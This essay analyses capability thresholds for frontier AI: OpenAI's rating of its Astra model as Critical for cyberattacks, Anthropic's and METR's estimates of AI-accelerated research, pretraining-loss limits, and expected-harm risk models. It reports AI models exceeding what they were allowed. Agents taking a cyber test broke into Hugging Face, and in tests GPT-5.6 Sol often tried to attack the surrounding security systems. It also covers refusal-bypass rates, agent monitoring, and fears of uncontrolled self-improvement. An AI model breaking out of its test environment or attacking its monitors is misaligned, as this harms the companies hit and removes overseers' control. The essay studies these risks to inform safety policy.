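If the success is real, it is a reasonable trigger for closer scrutiny. No model had completed the simulated attack before 2026, and an attacker who fails can often try again. A model with a 5% success rate has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, unless an early failure alerts the defenders. However, success in a simulation does not measure success against real companies. Anterola and colleagues accept this, and they intend the floor as a minimum trigger for safeguards, not a rule for deciding whether to release a model. They also say the floor would stand even if their dollar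 estimates of harm changed.

The proposed floor is the lowest of several thresholds, with higher ones covering autonomous discovery of flaws and complete attacks on hardened targets. Anterola and colleagues consider autonomous discovery already achieved for open-source software, citing a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days. They would measure finding flaws separately from developing exploits because the two abilities can advance at different speeds. One outside analysis put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

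No authority could currently enforce a minimum standard shared by all companies. California's SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a common standard.

### How the computing budget changes the score

The same model can pass or fail a test depending on how long it is allowed to work. In earlier tests on the 32-step network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues apply this finding to the completion rate, but it presumably concerned the number of steps completed, since the models tested at the time had not completed the attack.

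The improvement was roughly *log-linear*, meaning that each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of steps. For example, a model that completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and gains 5.9 steps from each tenfold increase would complete 15.9 steps with 100 million tokens.

| Tokens per run | Steps completed |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 10.0 |
| 100 million | 15.9 |
| 1 billion | 21.8 |
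| 10 billion | 27.7 |

Some runs would get further than these averages, so a model that fails all 10 runs with 100 million tokens might complete several with 10 times as many. An attacker backed by a government could afford the extra tokens.

Fixing the budget at 100 million tokens makes models easier to compare, but models will be able to do more with that budget as they become more efficient. In tests of exploit development, OpenAI found that its newer model Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer output tokens. Testers could report results at several budgets, or set the budget in dollars according to what a realistic attacker could pay. The definitions used by OpenAI and DeepMind specify no budget, so a company could test its model with a small one and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

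A model's score also depends on the software set-up it works through. Anterola and colleagues give a top success rate of about 20% on the full version of CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 real software flaws. They also report that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset, using OpenAI's own set-up. Different models produced these scores, so the set-up does not explain the whole gap. Still, a threshold of "50% on CyberGym" would mean little unless it named the version and the set-up.

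### How Astra became Critical

In August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded for the first time that it could not rule out that a model, the unreleased Astra, had reached its Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced tighter controls on networks and tools, monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

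On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

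By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. It based this on two kinds of evidence.

- **Benchmarks.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it discovered and used two zero-days.
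- **Expert-led tests.** Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The expert-led tests are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, since the targets were hardened and the flaws were new. They still do not settle whether Astra meets the definition, which requires exploits for "many" critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI describes complete attacks on one browser and one operating system, but does not report how many other targets Astra failed against or how far the experts guided it. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. The conclusion seems reasonable, given how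 much depends on browsers and operating systems, but another company could have read "many" more strictly and classed Astra as High.

Later tests support the decision. AISI's most demanding simulated network tests whether a model can carry out new kinds of attack on a hardened company, which is close to OpenAI's other criterion for Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the released version of Astra completed 11 tests before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. A dozen tests are enough to distinguish the original Astra from Sol. If the tests were comparable and the two models had equal success rates, the chance of one completing 11 out of 11 and the other none out of 12 would be less than one in a million.

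### What the Critical label changed

OpenAI paused only some of its development of Astra and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI believed that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra. The safeguards had to prevent criminals from using Astra to attack hardened systems, and to detect and stop harmful actions that Astra took on its own. The September announcement sets no pass mark for either requirement, so an outsider cannot tell how much weaker the safeguards could have been before OpenAI would have delayed the release further.

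When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 10 independent attempts, each with the same 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got past the refusals. Refusals alone would therefore not be enough. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitors accounts for misuse, so the chance of getting past the refusals is not the chance of a successful attack. At launch, OpenAI limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

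An unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra was responsible for the breach of Hugging Face, in which agents taking a cyber test broke into the company's systems. Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical, so OpenAI had not given the model behind the breach that rating. OpenAI was not monitoring that model either. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

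The Hugging Face breach showed a limit of capability thresholds, because the damage also depended on what a model tended to do without permission. OpenAI has since tested this by giving models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is weaker evidence if there were few tests. With no attempts in 20 tests, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its attempt rate would still reach 17%.

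### The promised rewrite

OpenAI said in its 18 August post that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. OpenAI did not appear to have published the revised framework by early December 2026.

OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" on 28 September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe. Its *Safety* news page lists no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses models under the Preparedness Framework's existing categories, including Critical cyber abilities. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, describes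 how the company contains and monitors models from research to release.

OpenAI has therefore changed its safeguards faster than its written thresholds. A revised Critical threshold could replace "many" with a count, such as working exploits for at least three of 10 widely used products, each developed within a stated budget and without human guidance. OpenAI might not want to publish the list of products, since developers could train models to do well on those targets. It could instead give the list to AISI before testing begins, so that AISI could independently check whether the model had crossed the threshold.

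## The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Testers could let Astra try to break into a hardened browser and see whether it succeeded. No such trial can show how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, which the largest developers track as a danger alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. To measure the speedup, a developer would have to know how fast its research would have gone without AI, which it never observes.

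Faster AI research harms nobody directly. Anterola and colleagues treat it separately from weapons and hacking because it can make other dangers worse, including loss of control over AI systems and the concentration of power in a few hands. Faster research also leaves less time for safety work. If a safety study takes a year and a much stronger generation of models arrives every year, the results are one generation out of date, or two if models arrive twice as fast.

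The greatest fear is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors and each generation speeds up work on the next. Kaplan argues that developers must not let this happen without human oversight while they are still unsure how to make AI reliably do what people intend.

### What has to double

A model can reach the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also reach it without such a model, if AI capabilities start to improve twice as fast, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions for this doubling:

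- Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.
- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can cross the threshold before the doubling has happened.

The policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Suppose the pace of progress depends equally on research labour $L$ and computing power $C$:

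$$\text{pace}\propto\sqrt{L\,C}.$$

If AI doubles what each researcher gets done and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double it. If labour mattered more, with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would have to become about 2.4 times as productive. Nobody knows the right exponent, so a company could measure productivity perfectly and still not know whether it had crossed the threshold.

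Two is also a round number, and a company improving 1.8 times as fast as before would have nearly the same trouble keeping its safety work up to date. The condition about further acceleration is closer to what developers fear, but it is harder to test because it concerns the future.

### A comparison nobody can observe

The obvious way to measure AI's effect is an experiment in which some people work without it, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had trouble doing this with software developers. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

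Companies can instead count what their staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that AI coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided each line of code is as good as before, but others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the pace of progress may not have doubled.

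Comparing current progress with past progress requires no control group without AI, but it cannot show why progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. A rule based only on a doubling of pace would have come close to counting a new training method as automated research.

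### METR's two reviews

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It objected that the staff survey was small, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own later tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

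METR then examined Anthropic much more closely, over 11 weeks of work at the company, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

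The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

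METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Treating the 95% interval as a probability distribution centred on 1.9 gives a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. This calculation excludes uncertainty about the method, which is at least as large as the uncertainty in the interval.

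The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate also depends on which models are included. The commentator Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With released models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

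METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Taken at face value, these figures bear directly on Anthropic's threshold. The pace is 0.9 above its old level, and 80% of that is 0.72, so without AI the company would now be improving at 1.18 times its old pace. Compared with that, AI has sped up progress by

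$$\frac{1.9}{1.18}\approx1.6.$$

Anthropic's policy compares the current pace of progress with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, and with its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. On METR's central figures, the current pace is almost double the earlier one but clearly less than double what Anthropic would manage today without AI. The same evidence can therefore put the company just below the threshold or well below it, depending on the baseline.

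### From "less than two" to a determination

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements (quoted in Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

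METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. "Less than two" was accurate, but it suggested a comfortable gap when the estimate was practically at the threshold.

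Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner traces how the company's statements changed over about two weeks.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
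| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The second amendment also dropped the statement that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

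Zinner argues that the system card and the second amendment can both be true, and the policy's wording supports this. Suppose Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the baseline pace in November and forecast 2.4 times for the following year. It would not have observed a doubling with Mythos 5.2, but it would expect one, which is enough under the policy. The two documents would contradict each other only if Anthropic had based its determination on the observed effects of Mythos 5.2, which the filing rules out.

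The distinction is not sharp, because a company measures its overall rate of progress largely from the scores of models it already has. The statements are easy to reconcile partly because the filing does not name the future models or say how large the expected acceleration will be or when it will happen. If the pace were 1.7 times the baseline a year later, Anthropic could still maintain that the doubling was coming. The Red List also lets assessors classify a species by a projected decline, but they measure that decline over a fixed period and state their assumptions. Anthropic could make its determination checkable in the same way by publishing a forecast such as "at least 2.2 times the baseline pace between November 2026 and November 2027".

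A company has good reason to act on a forecast, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. If it waits for a clear trend, it will recognise the acceleration only after much of it has happened. Anthropic had already made that mistake once, by its own account. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought even a forecast was unnecessary, because she concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

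Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to slow down. The policy describes plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

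### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, so readers cannot examine the kind of evidence Anthropic says it based its determination on.

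Readers could judge the evidence more easily in the February review than in November. Anthropic's argument in February was weak, but anyone could see that a survey of 16 people was a poor basis for it. In November the evidence was much richer and METR's conclusion was more alarming, but outsiders had to take most of the evidence on trust. METR does not claim that the hidden evidence is conclusive. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

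Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that on 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report or an explanation of each redaction. Anthropic declined on 4 December. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons against publishing the evidence don't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

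Byrne's distinction is sound. If the redacted details would help competitors, publishing them could speed up the process the threshold is meant to control, but showing them to a few readers bound to secrecy would be much less risky. Those readers would need technical help to interpret the material, because a committee that received only the raw evidence might find it no easier to judge than METR did.

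### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

A single number that every company measured in the same way would reveal fewer secrets and allow direct comparison. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed *pretraining loss*. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and carry out tasks. The loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. If the model gave a probability of $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$ in a test text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

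$$\ell=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

A lower loss means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

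Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Loss has a clear advantage over training compute because it also falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. Loss would probably have reflected the gains that let Anthropic build frontier models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

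OpenAI's pretraining loss has also been changing quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. A company that agreed to stop at 0.70 until its monitoring improved might have very little time to improve it before reaching that loss.

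The factor of seven does not mean that OpenAI's research as a whole became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. This slow baseline makes the recent fall in loss look more dramatic. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

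Kaplan's first objection to a limit based on loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. His reply, published on 4 December, compares OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability index, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
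| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 alike, despite a gap of 15.5 points between them. It would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. First, they could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as strong, at almost no cost. For instance, a developer whose test set consisted of code might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. Second, companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is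 right, a limit on loss alone could make models more dangerous.

Comparing loss across companies is also hard, as Mowshowitz notes, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

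These objections apply to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted other measurements as well. Kaplan's counterproposal is to track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking overall capability would close the gap left by reinforcement learning, because o3 would have reached a limit on it before GPT-4.5 did. But METR had just spent 11 weeks trying to estimate the speedup in AI research, and its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Loss is a precise but incomplete measure, and the speedup, which matters most, is still too uncertain to serve as a strict limit.

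### A test for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues would base a common threshold for automated research on the observed rate of AI progress. They argue that such a threshold would cover the existing definitions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An assessor chooses a way to measure progress, establishes a baseline trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. The assessor does not have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, or prove that AI caused the change.

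A simple version shows how such a test could work. Fit a straight line $a+bt$ to the best scores on a capability index during the baseline period, where $b$ is the normal gain per year. Individual models typically land within $s$ points of the line. A new model with score $S$, released at time $t$, breaks the trend if

$$S>a+bt+2s.$$

Suppose scores normally rise by 12 points a year, with a typical scatter of 3 points, and the test triggers when models score 6 points above that trend. If the pace doubles, models gain an extra 12 points a year over the old trend, so they take about six months to trigger the test. A larger margin would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to reach. Anthropic's policy can avoid this delay by relying on expectations, but outsiders can't check the judgement behind them.

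A single jump can also trigger the test, since one unusually good model could exceed the line by 6 points even if later models improved no faster than before. Reasoning models might well have triggered it in 2024. This would be a false alarm for someone worried about recursive self-improvement, but it may still be a useful warning for someone worried mainly about the time available for safety work, since a sudden jump shortens that time whatever caused it.

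The baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose the pace of progress rises by half every year, from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. By the third year, it has more than doubled. But if the assessor updates the baseline annually, each year is only 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and progress would never reach a threshold set at a doubling, however fast it became. The baseline's starting date also matters. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. If Epoch AI's earlier acceleration of 90% also applied to Anthropic, the company's current pace would be about 3.6 times that of the two years before.

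Outsiders could run such a test on public benchmark scores, which makes it much easier to audit than Anthropic's determination. But companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic came from those models. An auditor would also need the scores of unreleased models to catch a change of pace early.

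## Thresholds stated as expected harm

Faster AI research could make every other danger worse, but a regulator cannot tell from a change in its pace how many people would be hurt or how much money they would lose. Some researchers want thresholds stated in those terms. *Expected harm* is the number of attempts to cause harm, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year.

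### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company, or preferably a regulator, first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. In practice, companies would rely mainly on the capability threshold, because they can test what a model does more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause.

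As under the EU code, a limit set in advance is harder for a company to relax to suit a release. A common unit also exposes inconsistency between thresholds. If a company's biology threshold allows ten expected deaths a year and its cyber threshold allows the equivalent of 1,000, the company is probably putting its safety effort in the wrong place. Since the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers can meet it with better ones as they invent them.

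Koessler and colleagues do not want decisions to rest on the limit alone while estimates are so poor. Exceeding it might trigger further tests or a notice to the company's board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop a release.

Whoever writes the limit also has to decide what it covers. A limit on one danger should be stricter than a limit on several together. American regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the sum of the old limits. The time period matters too, since a limit on harm within 12 months would exclude harm from a weapon that takes three years to build.

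For dangers that already exist, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But they warn that if each company treats its rivals' expected models as part of the background risk, each can call its own contribution small, and all of them can behave recklessly.

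### What aviation and nuclear regulators can measure

Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a design meets it would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure, which is impossible in practice, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 31,600 hours. Both then fail together about once in a billion hours. Manufacturers can test a part for tens of thousands of hours, and airlines record how long their aircraft fly.

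Nuclear engineers similarly work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also ask experts for numbers when they have few records, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). AI assessors use expert judgement too, but have far fewer measurements to combine with it.

There are few past incidents, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Even in cybercrime, which is common, attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often keep quiet about their losses. Attackers also deliberately look for the weakest defence, whereas mechanical parts such as valves fail through wear. How criminals used last year's models may be a poor guide to how they will use this year's.

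The precise limits used in older industries are less helpful for choosing a limit for AI than they look. Many regulators cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million a year, but Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied the figure from one another. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

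Shipping regulators are an exception, because they weighed risks against benefits systematically. They worked out how much benefit should justify one expected death, using aviation as their model and company revenue as the measure of benefit. This method would work poorly for AI if much of AI's value comes from scientific advances that earn developers little revenue.

### Six steps from a test score to a loss

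Murray and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, have developed a method for estimating AI risk in six steps.

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their cyber example gives 560 combinations, most of which they discard as rare, unrealistic or repetitive.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
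3. Estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI, from crime statistics, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, such as its score on a hacking benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, again and again, to obtain a distribution of total harm.

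Small changes in several quantities can together produce a large change in risk. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8% and $600,000, none of them doubles, but the expected harm rises to $173 million, about 3.5 times as much.

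The same team applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). It divided each attack into stages, such as gaining entry and moving through the network, and multiplied together the chances of passing each stage. It used two benchmarks as indicators, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each.

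One of those indicators, the Cybench benchmark, quickly became outdated. The team wanted benchmarks that models were still far from mastering, and the best Cybench score it used was 55%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as too easy. An assessor can still use the team's estimates for a model that solves every task, but they don't distinguish that model from a much stronger one.

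*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a September workshop paper, describes the field's foundation as a "small number of research publications", including work on this method.

### Asking experts for numbers

The fifth step depends on *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining numerical judgements. The team uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The experts then compare answers and reasons and revise their own answers privately, and an analyst combines the revised answers. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the range and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

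The protocol has roots in ecology. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues published a practical guide to it in an ecology journal in 2018, and Burgman had earlier worked on a study of how Red List assessors handle uncertainty. In a test published the same year as the guide, 76 people in eight groups used the protocol to forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled answers were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion made both more accurate.

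This is encouraging evidence for the procedure, but it comes from forecasts that researchers could score against what happened on the reef, which nobody can yet do for an estimate of how often criminals would succeed with a hypothetical model.

SaferAI's team first tried the protocol with one benchmark and one quantity, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). For the larger study, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They all worked on one scenario, in which criminals break into a small company, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. The team asked each expert for up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability.

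Their answers varied most for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and this spread grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Answers about probabilities varied less, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they measured the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38. The expert with the lowest correlation was about as confident when far from the group's average as when close to it. One participant's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure for attacks without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

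A few extreme answers can dominate expected harm. In the ransomware scenario, the experts' mean estimate of total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. Suppose, for example, that eight experts expect losses of $50 million and a ninth expects $5 billion. The mean is $600 million, 12 times what eight of the nine believe. The ninth may be right, and a regulator worried about disasters should not ignore that answer, but using the mean gives one person enormous influence over the estimate.

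The other eight scenarios had no human panel. Instead, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of other quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk could be less than a tenth as large.

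In two scenarios, the simulated answers implied that the AI of the time made attacks less harmful. The team attributes this partly to answer ranges that were too narrow. Given these problems, the team is right to advise against using its exact numbers for decisions.

### How the $67.9 billion estimate works

Anterola and colleagues borrowed this method's structure for their cyber estimate, but they chose most of the numbers themselves instead of asking a panel. They started from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for global security spending.

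Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. They then estimated how many extra attacks criminals would make if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service.

| Attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
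| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
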